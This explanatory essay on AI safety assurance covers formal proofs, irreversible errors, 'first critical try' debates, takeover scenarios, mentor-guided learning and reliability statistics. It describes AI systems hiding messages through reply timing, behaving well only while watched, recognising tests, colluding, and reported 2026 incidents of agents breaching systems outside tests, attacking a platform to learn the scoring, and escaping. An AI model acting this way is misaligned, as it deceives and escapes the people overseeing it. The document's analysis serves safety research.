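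Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI could not carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity without one. This does not show that a good enough model for a safety proof is possible, since an attacker's model has to work for only one plan, while a defender's has to cover every plan the attacker might choose. The AI's own model may also be impossible for people to read.

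#### Viruses, chatbots and other hard cases

Dickson doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a new virus inside a whole human body to predict whether it is harmful. Ammann thinks a narrower check is enough. A virus has to enter a cell before it can infect anyone, so scientists could model how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. If none of these interactions lets the virus in, it can't infect people. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for the sake of safety. It wouldn't catch DNA that does harm in other ways, such as by enabling a common bacterium to make a toxin.

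Omohundro proposes a simpler scheme in his comments, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and a secure gate would stop the synthesiser from making anything else. Engineers could plausibly prove that the gate obeys the list, but the board would have to judge whether each sequence could harm people. New research would also have to wait for the board's decisions.

Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what counts as safe, and better suited to power grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates defend the approach's feasibility using closed, well-understood fields, but talk about powerful general AI when explaining why it matters. Another commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work a system restricted in this way could do, which bears on whether companies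 would build it.

#### Zero failures, for a short time

Dickson says advocates believe they can guarantee a 0% failure rate for complex AI systems in the physical world. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues does not rely on such a guarantee, because a specification can include probabilities of harm. Dickson's criticism is unfair to that paper, whose definition allows a bound on risk as well as a proof that there is no risk. The criticism applies better to Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of making violations "provably physically impossible".

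Dickson expects guarantees to last only for short periods. Ammann partly agrees but thinks short guarantees can be used repeatedly. Suppose an AI drives a car and a simple backup system can brake and pull over. Before each move, the verifier has to prove only that the backup could still stop the car safely afterwards. If it can't prove this, the backup takes over. In the language of viability theory, the car never leaves the set of states from which the backup can reach safety. The method works only if a safe state exists and the backup can reach it, and there might be no such state for a world that had handed its farms, factories and armies to AI.

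#### Help that comes too late

Dickson accepts that AI will make proofs easier to produce, but thinks modelling and specification are the harder work. He expects AI to transform that work only once it is superintelligent, which would be too late. Ammann expects AI to help much earlier, by suggesting parts of a model and searching for surprising consequences that reveal gaps in it, while human experts audit the result. Ordinary coding agents found the errors in Ye and colleagues' specifications, which supports her view that AI can help before it is superintelligent. But those specifications described software, and neither side has shown how fast AI can improve a model of a society or an epidemic.

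#### Is this the machine in the proof?

Even a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser would not show a buyer that the machine on the bench matched it. The machine might contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and Dickson concludes that people would have to inspect it repeatedly. Ammann suggests using tamper-evident chips and cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system. She concedes that the hardware must then be trustworthy, so people would have to inspect the chip factory instead.

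An approved answer could also contain a hidden message. Ammann would defend against this by demanding a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, so each use conveys at most one bit, though a thousand uses might convey a thousand. A commenter points out that the AI could also send information through the time it takes to reply. If the specification left out reply time, the AI could do this without invalidating the proof of uniqueness.

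### What cheaper proofs leave unsolved

If AI could prove any provable statement within a second, at no cost, a project like seL4, which took 20 person-years, would take almost no work. Companies could no longer say that verification was too expensive, and software without the familiar kinds of security flaw might become normal. Ammann considers this a large benefit in itself, because verified software could end the race between attackers who find bugs and defenders who fix them.

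The rest of the risk would remain. Let m be the chance that the model or the specification fails to fit the world in some way that matters. Suppose the verifier has proved that the chance of catastrophe is at most δ when they do fit. The overall chance of catastrophe is then at most

m + δ.

If m is 5% and δ is 0.1%, the total is 5.1%. A perfect theorem prover that brought δ to zero would still leave 5%, not counting the chance that the proof contains a mistake. To get the total below 1%, people would have to improve the model and the specification, mostly through experiments and argument.

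Better provers can help a little with m. They can show that two rules contradict each other, or that a rule permits something its writers never intended, though a person still has to recognise that it is unintended. If somebody types a limit of 100 units into the dose controller where the doctor meant 10, the specification is still consistent and the controller meets it, so only someone who knows about patients would notice the error. Tegmark and Omohundro give a real example. They write that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000". A proof that nobody could launch without the code would have been true but almost worthless.

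As proofs become easier to produce, people will rely on rules in more places. This could also make the specification problem worse, because a strong optimiser searches for whatever the rules allow. For existential safety, the specification would have to cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and nobody has formally defined what it means for people to keep real influence over their future.

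### From one system to a civilisation

A hospital could connect two of the dose controllers to the same patient. Each would stay within its limit of 10 units an hour, so the patient could receive 20. Both proofs would still be correct, because neither specification covers a second pump. Engineers can fix this by proving a limit for the whole hospital, if somebody is responsible for all of it.

Proving that each AI system is safe for its owner wouldn't prove that the world is safe. Critch and Krueger's *ARCHES* distinguishes one person delegating to one AI system from many people delegating to many, and stresses that success in the first case doesn't ensure success in the second. For example, a thousand investment funds might each have an AI with a proof that it will never lose more than 5%, because it sells as soon as prices start to fall. The proof assumes that somebody will buy, which is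 reasonable for one fund but false when all thousand sell at once. The systems' owners may also want incompatible things. If two rival states each specify that their own forces must stay stronger than the other's, both specifications can't be met, and two systems trying to meet them could drive an arms race.

Some owners won't use proofs at all. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a global standard under which all sufficiently powerful hardware blocks unproved code. The standard would have to cover chips already sold, and every government with a chip industry would have to enforce it. Suppose 100 organisations run dangerous systems, and each has a 99.9% chance of keeping this block in place in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 succeed is about 90% over one year and 37% over ten. One lapse needn't be fatal, but at that rate people would need other defences against the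 systems that escaped.

Attackers make such averages less reliable because they look for the assumption that is easiest to break. Omohundro accepts that proofs about software protect only against attacks through the digital channels that its designers considered. Proofs against physical attacks need a model of the device and of what the attacker can do to it. Both kinds of proof may miss a thief who bribes the engineer with the signing key.

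Formal methods could still help rivals trust each other. Ammann points out that a company could use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show that a computing cluster had stayed below an agreed limit without revealing what it was training. Two companies that want to prepare before they go ahead could use such proofs to check on each other, which would remove one reason to defect. The proofs would cover only declared clusters, so finding undeclared ones would require inspectors, informants and satellites.

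## Why do irreversible errors stand in the way of proof?

Engineers who rely on a false assumption usually find out because something fails. They then correct the model, redo the proof and try again. This is how people normally reduce the m in the bound m + δ, where m is the chance that the model or the specification doesn't fit the world. An *irreversible error* is a mistake that causes a loss no later action can undo. If the first serious misfit leads to one, people can't use the failure to improve the model, so they need a small m before they start. Space engineers know this problem well, because they can't send someone to repair a probe.

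### Two losses at Mars

NASA's Viking 1 lander reached Mars in July 1976 and was still sending pictures and weather data six years later. By 1982 its batteries were wearing out, and experts advised discharging them to a set voltage instead of for a set time. Engineers radioed the new instructions to the lander in November and never received another signal from it. According to Mudgway (1983), *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, they later worked out that the battery instructions had overwritten the settings that kept the main antenna pointing at Earth. Mudgway dates the upload to 19 November, but according to NASA's mission page, contact ended on 11 November after a faulty command.

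One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through the main antenna. Ten months earlier, engineers had prepared for the loss of the second receiver with a program that would start a transmission after about two months without commands. But that signal had to go through the same antenna, so a single mistake threatened the backup as well.

The lander may still have been able to receive commands. The engineers estimated where its antenna was pointing and judged that a strong signal would still reach it from the side. In February 1983 they sent 30 commands every 20 minutes, and later they tried the spare transmitter. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's release *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), by April the engineers thought they would probably never regain contact, though they still planned to listen for the automatic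 signal in May. Mudgway leaves open why the lander stayed silent.

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992, and it was due to enter orbit around Mars eleven months later. Three days before that, it began to pressurise its fuel tanks. Controllers had programmed it to switch off its transmitter during this step, to protect the transmitter from the shock of the valves firing. They expected 14 minutes of silence, but they never heard from the spacecraft again.

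The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) had neither wreckage nor data from the moment of failure. It examined 59 scenarios and found the most probable one by elimination. In that scenario, some oxidiser leaked backwards during the long flight through valves that should have stopped it, and condensed in cold pipes. When the pressure came on, the oxidiser met fuel, burned on contact and burst a pipe. The board stressed that its evidence supported this account but didn't prove it, and it couldn't rule out three other causes. JPL's report on its own inquiry, *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*, also lists the leak as a possible cause.

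Tests after the loss showed that identical valves without any defect could have leaked one or two grams of oxidiser in eleven months. The board calculated that burning about 20 milligrams could heat a centimetre of the titanium pipe by 500 °C, enough for it to lose nearly all its strength. But most of the tests that mixed the two liquids produced no surge in pressure, and none of them simulated weightlessness. So even when investigators knew what to look for, they couldn't fully reproduce flight conditions on the ground.

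Learning from earlier failures may have contributed to Mars Observer's failure. According to the American Institute of Physics, the original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. Doing this early had caused trouble on other spacecraft, so in February 1992 managers decided to wait until Mars Observer was close to Mars. The board suspected that valves meant to hold for five days then had to hold for eleven months. It also criticised the team for relying too much on equipment inherited from satellites with very different missions.

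### What people can test safely

In 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky used both spacecraft to explain why he thinks people get only one real attempt at superintelligence. He suggested calling this the "irretrievability problem", because he found that people kept misunderstanding "one shot". The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People can safely experiment only on AI that wouldn't kill everyone if the experiment went wrong.
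2. Any theory of how to survive more dangerous AI therefore has to rest on experiments with safer AI.
3. The dangerous conditions will differ from the safe ones, if only because the AI could then win.
4. If the theory turns out to be wrong under those conditions, nobody will be left to correct it.

This is why statistical guarantees don't carry over. Under such a guarantee, future cases will resemble the tested ones if both come from the same source. Here the sources differ, because the tests come only from the safe side. Yudkowsky compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. Even if the borrower hasn't changed, they may have a reason to steal only the billion.

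Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance (the figures here are invented) that a new system is deceptive, meaning that it behaves well for as long as it would lose a fight with people. If deceptive and honest systems pass every safe test equally often, the chance is still 20% after a thousand passes. If deceptive systems reveal themselves in 1% of tests, 300 clean results lower it to about 1.2%. More testing helps only if the fault sometimes shows itself before it becomes fatal.

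Yudkowsky adds that mathematics can't prove AI safe, even in principle, and denies that he ever hoped it could. He is right about the physical world, since a proof like the one for the dose controller protects a patient only if its assumptions hold. With superintelligence, the first full test of those assumptions may come when failure is already fatal.

Errors can be irreversible even when the danger arrives gradually. In 1940 the German army entered France one battalion after another, but France couldn't rebuild its fortifications before the next battalion arrived. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay restated the point in terms of control theory, saying that people lose control when a system drifts off course faster than they can notice and correct it. By that standard, people may survive a sudden danger if they respond quickly, but a gradual danger may be fatal if nobody notices it.

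### How much carries over?

Paul Christiano had earlier accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Christiano accepts that there may be a critical try, but expects people to learn a lot beforehand by ordinary trial and error. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never said people would learn nothing, only that they wouldn't learn enough.

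So the two sides are closer than the tone of their exchanges suggests. They disagree about an amount that neither can measure well.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that critical tries are common and mostly harmless. Drinking from a new bottle of water is one, because a person can't learn from the mistake if the water turns out to be poisoned, but the water is almost certainly fine. We can't tell how likely an error is from the fact that it would be final, so Yudkowsky's argument needs separate reasons to expect one. He has offered many elsewhere, including that training may not produce the goals it aims for.

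Carlsmith also notes that people sometimes succeed at difficult technical projects the first time, as they did with the Moon landing. They practise where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough to teach them what they need. Two months before the landing, Apollo 10 flew nearly the whole mission except the final descent. The Mars Observer team also had experience from earlier spacecraft, but nobody had tried those valves on an eleven-month flight. Both teams understood the physics far better than anyone understands what goes on inside a large neural network, so the Moon landing is weak evidence that people would get advanced AI right the first time.

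The risk from a fault depends heavily on when it appears. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, expects that systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to study the behaviour. If a fault appears only in much stronger systems, developers can't study it early, but weaker systems without the fault could do a great deal of safety research before then. Neither opportunity is reliable if weaker systems have a hidden fault that also spoils their research.

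Another commenter thinks the answer depends on the kind of failure people should expect. If a badly aligned system schemes to seize power, a single failure can be irreversible. If it cheats on its tasks or behaves erratically in unfamiliar situations, people may well survive and fix it. An assessor would then need to estimate both the overall chance of failure and the chance that a failure involves scheming. Systems that don't scheme can still do harm, though, particularly if they control weapons or laboratories.

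Another reader observed that in war both sides have only one try, and one of them usually wins. Germany's attack in 1940 was a gamble it couldn't repeat, and it worked. An AI that tried to take over would also have to succeed at something it had never done before. These are fair reasons to doubt that having one try makes failure nearly certain. But people may be in a worse position than the AI, because a failed takeover might not stop them from building another system that tries, and they would then have to win every time.

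### More than one critical try

Carlsmith says a critical try begins when AI gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. He distinguishes four ways this could happen.

| Who could take over | What would have to happen | What might prevent the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One system by itself | That system tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single system |
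| Several systems together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Depend less on AI to guard against AI, and block coordination |
| Several systems separately, within a short time | They all seek power at about the same time | Very hard, because blocking coordination isn't enough |
| Several systems separately, over a long time | They seek power one after another, and people don't recover in between | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

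Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single system ever has this advantage. That could let humanity avoid the most familiar kind of critical try without giving up advanced AI. But defending against one powerful system may require others, for instance to protect computers from an AI hacker. The defenders and the attacker might then be able to take over together.

Systems that can't communicate could still act at about the same time. A war might make it easier for all of them to seize power, or one system's attempt might prompt others to join in before people restore order.

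Yudkowsky answers that a balance of rival AI systems is also a plan that people can't retry if it fails. He also expects superintelligent systems to make deals with each other that exclude people. His first point is correct but applies to any plan, including a worldwide ban. The second is a prediction and could be wrong.

Passing one critical try may not be enough. A company could build a stronger system next year, and Carlsmith warns that people might not know when a critical try was under way. If such tries never end, humanity has a chance of passing them all only if the risk per try falls fast enough for the sum of the risks to stay finite. After the first success, people do have some better evidence, because they have seen how at least one system behaves when it could have taken over, which they could not learn from any safe test. How much that helps depends on how closely the next system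 resembles the last. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggests treating "first" as a matter of degree, so that a try is more of a first try the less it has in common with everything before it.

### Learners that can't start again

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of the problem. A *learning agent* is a program that chooses actions in a world it doesn't know, sees some of the results, and tries to do better. Theorists measure its *regret*, the gap between the reward it collects and the reward a better-informed decision-maker would have collected. Under a good guarantee, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

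According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), nearly all such guarantees assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Some theorists let the agent restart from time to time, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious form of the assumption compares the agent only with the best that anyone could still do after the agent's mistakes. By that measure, an agent that has ruined everything can have zero regret, because nothing it does afterwards makes a difference.

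To see why theorists want some such assumption, imagine two doors, one leading to lasting reward and the other to death. The agent has no information about which is which. If it picks the left door with probability a, and a fair coin has decided which door is fatal, its chance of dying is

a × ½ + (1 − a) × ½ = ½.

The answer is the same for every a, so no method of choosing helps. If there are ten pairs of doors, each arranged by a new toss, an agent that has survived nine pairs has learned nothing about the tenth. Its chance of surviving all ten, before it starts, is (½)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

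A reliable sign above the doors would change this, as the harmless test did for people unsure which world they lived in. If each sign is right 99% of the time, an agent that follows them has about a 90% chance of surviving all ten pairs, and if each is right 99.9% of the time, the chance is 99%. The two-door example shows that nobody can guarantee survival in every possible world, and that any guarantee has to draw on knowledge acquired safely. It doesn't show that humanity's odds are even, because people who face decisions about AI have some information.

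#### Why exploring agents die

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved a related result about agents that never stop learning. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its choices eventually become as good as those of someone who knew how the world worked. An agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every world that a computer could simulate is certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated. This holds if, roughly, the agent's situation in the actual world never gets so good that it has nothing better to look for.

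An untried course of action might always lead to something better, so the agent has to keep trying everything to be sure of finding it. Sooner or later it will try whatever would destroy it, unless it has already lost the ability to try it.

Suppose one of ten levers kills the agent. If the agent pulls a random lever on 1% of days, it has a 0.1% chance of dying each day and about a 2.6% chance of lasting ten years. If it instead experiments more and more rarely, with probability 1/n² on day n, it has about an 84% chance of never pulling the fatal lever. But experimenting so rarely also gives it at least an 84% chance of never trying any other particular lever in its experiments, including the best one.

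This theorem doesn't apply to every agent, and an agent can be very useful without becoming optimal in every conceivable world. But the theorem does mean that a developer who promises both unlimited learning and permanent safety has to explain where knowledge of the dangers will come from.

### Asking someone who knows

In Plaut and colleagues' work, the agent gets that knowledge from a *mentor*, such as a surgeon who supervises a surgical robot. At each step the agent can ask the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent aims to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

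The agent must be able to apply an answer to similar situations. A patient with a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, usually needs the same treatment as one with a 3 mm spot. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by n numbers, so that any two lie some distance apart. Suppose the agent is in situation s and copies what the mentor did in an earlier situation s′. They assume that its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the chance it would have had with the mentor's own choice for s by at most

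L × (distance between s and s′),

where L is a constant. If L is 0.5 and the distance is 0.002, copying the old answer adds at most 0.1% to the risk.

An ordinary learning program proposes each action. The agent then looks for a past situation in which it asked the mentor and the mentor chose that action. If it finds one within a distance ε of the current one, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and copies what the mentor does. It also occasionally asks at random, to keep training the program. A wrong proposal can get through, but it adds at most L × ε to the risk, because the mentor took the same action in a very similar situation.

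For a task of T steps, Plaut and colleagues set ε at T^(−1/(n+1)). They prove that the total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, then goes to zero as T grows. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

so the share of steps on which the agent asks also goes to zero. A third part of the proof shows that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's too. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for a world with irreversible errors and endlessly many situations.

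The following estimates ignore constants and logarithms. In a task of a million steps where one number is enough to describe a situation, ε is 0.001. About 32 wrong proposals get through and add at most 0.032 × L to the total risk, and the agent asks on about 3% of steps. With ten numbers it asks on about 53% of steps, and with a hundred on about 93%. With ten numbers, the share would fall to 1% only if the task lasted about 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the agent improves very slowly when situations are complicated, and say the method isn't ready for practical use.

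They also assume that the agent can see its whole situation and measure exactly how much it differs from past ones. Reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is still unsolved in machine learning, and a superintelligence would have to do it in a world that it was changing.

#### Is there a mentor for superintelligence?

The theorem guarantees only that the agent will be almost as safe as its mentor. A surgeon can draw on experience with many patients when mentoring, but nobody has experience guiding a superintelligence or acting in a world that contains one. If the best available mentor had a 20% chance of leading humanity to catastrophe, an agent that learned perfectly from that mentor would carry about the same risk.

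People can be poor mentors in other ways. A system that acts thousands of times a second can't wait for an answer at every unfamiliar step. A person may also approve a plan whose later effects they don't understand. If a slightly weaker AI is the mentor instead, somebody still has to explain why its answers are safe.

A cautious mentor might need much less knowledge if they answer "do nothing" whenever they are unsure. This works well when doing nothing is safe, as it often is for a warehouse robot, but badly when the system already runs the power grid or a rival system is attacking. Doing nothing also makes the agent less useful, so a company in a race would be tempted to overrule the mentor.

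The theorem assumes that the agent follows the procedure, so developers would still have to show that their agent does. A system with its own goals might not ask if it predicted that asking would get it stopped.

Plaut and colleagues hope that later work will remove the need for a mentor and let agents learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. For example, someone who survives food poisoning may handle food more carefully afterwards. Christiano and Carlsmith expect humanity to learn about AI in much the same way, but Plaut and colleagues' current model does not include this kind of learning.

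### The escapes of 2026

AI agents provided several such experiences in 2026. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly, which gave the models access to systems outside the exercise. Reuters reported that the company had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September.

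OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the platform for AI models, from 11 to 13 July, also during a security test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

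People who expect to learn from non-fatal failures can point out that the damage was limited and humanity survived with its institutions intact. Outsiders were able to study what happened, and OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its controls. The agents also misbehaved openly enough to leave a record. If AI is going to evade safeguards, it is much better for people to discover this while they can still shut it down.

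Yudkowsky's side can cite the same events. Two leading companies relied on barriers that didn't hold, and OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents. The lessons of July didn't prevent another OpenAI model from escaping and reaching the internet in September. The record also leaves out any incidents that nobody noticed.

It is also unclear how far this experience carries over. Developers may learn a lot about careless or dishonest problem-solving from agents that chase a test score, but little about a system that hides its intentions until it can win. In these incidents, an agent that followed Plaut and colleagues' procedure would have stopped to ask for help once its surroundings no longer resembled a test. But it would have had to notice the difference, which the people who set up the tests had also missed in the cases Anthropic disclosed.

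## How much confidence can be had without a formal proof?

Companies release AI systems without proof that they are safe, relying on good test results and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Aviation engineers have faced the same problem since computers began to fly aircraft, and have worked out how much confidence a clean test record justifies.

### What a clean test record shows

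If a system fails with probability p in every trial, independently of the other trials, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3. So after n clean trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about

3/n,

because a system with a higher rate would have got through the tests less than 5% of the time. A thousand clean trials rule out failure rates above 0.3%, and every further tenfold gain in safety takes ten times as many trials. Critical equipment on civil airliners has to cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still need 34 years.

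*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), examines whether fixing bugs during testing would shorten the time needed. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after testers removed one bug and on 0.08% after they removed six. If that trend continued, the program would meet a typical flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take hundreds of thousands of years, because the bugs found late are the ones that rarely cause failures.

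Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem another way. Someone who starts out knowing nothing about a system's failure rate, and then watches it run for t hours without a failure, should put the chance that it lasts another s hours at

t / (t + s).

If nothing else is known about a system, a year without a failure gives only an even chance of a second failure-free year. People usually know something about a system before they test it, but for very high reliability, nearly all the confidence has to come from that earlier knowledge. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who tests a system for a thousand hours can conclude that it will probably run for a million only if they essentially believed this before the test began.

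A similar formula applies to methods. If a method has succeeded all n times it was tried, and nothing else is known about it, its chance of succeeding next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). An alignment technique that had worked on ten models in a row would have a 92% chance of working on the eleventh, provided the eleventh was no harder than the others.

Computers have since become much faster, so engineers can simulate far longer tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) welcome this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted.

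### Why tests of AI count for less

The 3/n rule requires independent trials under the conditions of real use, and AI tests often meet neither requirement. So even a billion conversations, which a popular chatbot can go through in a short time, may provide less evidence than they appear to.

Suppose a test of 1,000 questions consists of 50 variants each of 20 scenarios. If a model treats all the variants of a scenario alike, the test provides only 20 independent trials. A perfect score then rules out failure rates above about 14%, whereas with 1,000 independent trials it would rule out rates above about 0.3%.

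Real use also brings up situations that testers didn't think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Employees saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited access. Gradual release worked here because people could still respond after the failures.

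Test results also go out of date when the model changes. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. The newer model was more deceptive about what it had done and more likely to go beyond what its user had authorised. Internal tests caught the problem, but months of good behaviour by the older model would have been a poor guide to the newer one's behaviour.

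A deeper difficulty is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could tell test transcripts from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Models are far more capable now, so they can probably do this better. If a model recognises 99% of its tests and behaves well whenever it does, 1,000 clean results contain only about ten informative trials, which rule out failure rates above about 26%. Making tests harder to tell from real use therefore helps more than adding tests of the same kind.

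### The chance that the argument is wrong

Where testing runs out, people rely on arguments, and those can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk *if the calculation is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

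A proof might put the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion but have a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 10%. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, to the total risk. That is a million times the proof's figure and nearly all of the total, so lowering the proof's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

These percentages are invented, but flaws are common enough for the point to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large medical database would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

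Their most striking example is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test on 1 March 1954. The bomb's designers expected it to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. Fallout spread over parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers understood the physics and knew that the stakes were high, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, an ingredient that supplied much of the energy. A machine could have checked every line of their calculation without finding this omission.

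A flawed argument for safety can still reach a true conclusion. Before physicists started a particle collider at Brookhaven, a safety analysis put the chance that it would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 0.01% chance of error at each step would have meant a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the analysis relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion.

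Uncertainty about an argument could lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can't be much lower and could be far higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that extreme.

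The same reasoning limits formal proofs. The bound m + δ counts every misfit between the model and the world as fatal. Ord and colleagues' formula allows that the world may survive a misfit, but it requires an estimate of how often that would happen. Littlewood and Strigini observe that finding an error in a proof gives no information about the system's real failure rate, which could be anywhere from very low to very high. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Assessors could use such a record to estimate the 1% in the example instead of guessing it.

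Separate arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the risk of error. The first argument in a safety study of the Geneva collider was that any tiny black holes it produced would evaporate. The second was that any that didn't evaporate would probably keep an electric charge that made them easy to stop, so cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. The third was that, even if this was wrong, dense stars would have trapped such black holes, and dangerous ones would have destroyed the stars before they reached the ages astronomers observe. Three arguments that each have a 1% chance of failing would all fail one time in a million if their errors were independent, but the chance would still be 1% if they could fail only through the same misunderstanding of gravity.

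### Safeguards that fail together

Independence matters just as much when companies combine safeguards. Five layers that each fail 10% of the time will all fail once in 100,000 times if they are independent, and once in ten if their failures always have the same cause. If there is a 1% chance that a single cause defeats every layer, for instance because a model has learned to deceive everybody who oversees it, the total risk is about 1%, and doubling the number of layers barely changes it.

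John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Engineers had hoped that different teams would make different mistakes, so that their versions could outvote a faulty one. One reason for the shared failures, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely.

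Testing can reveal that safeguards fail together, but it can't show that they fail independently at the low failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a hundred-year test would most likely see no joint failures, and engineers who assumed independence would believe their system was a thousand times safer than it was.

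Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, presented at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, ask which methods of aligning AI would fail under the same conditions. They consider seven conditions:

- **Cost:** the method makes AI slower, weaker or more expensive, so developers skip it.
- **Leaps:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
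- **Deception:** models learn early in training to fake good aims.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- **Spread:** narrow training, such as on insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- **Judging:** checking a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- **Carry-over:** good behaviour in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations.

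In the table, ✗ means that the method may fail under that condition, and a question mark means that the answer is unclear.

| Method | Cost | Leaps | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Judging | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rate a model's answers | | ✗ | ✗ | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| An AI rates them by written principles | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
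| AIs debate before a human judge | ? | ✗ | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Engineers adjust a model's internal representations | | | ✗ | | | | ✗ |
| "Scientist AI", which explains the world but has no goals in it | ✗ | ? | | ? | | | |
| Iterated amplification: people split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then train a stronger one on the results | ✗ | | | | | | ✗ |

The top three methods are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share nearly all their weaknesses. By this analysis, adding AI ratings to human ratings covers no new condition. Debate and adjusted representations complement each other much better, since carry-over is the only condition marked for both, but nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the other problems, though a company in a race may refuse to pay for them.

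Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the marks in their table are judgements, not measurements. They also contradict themselves in places. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks it for neither. A mark means only that failure is reasonably possible, so nobody can calculate the chance of joint failure from the table. The table is more useful for choosing which combinations to test.

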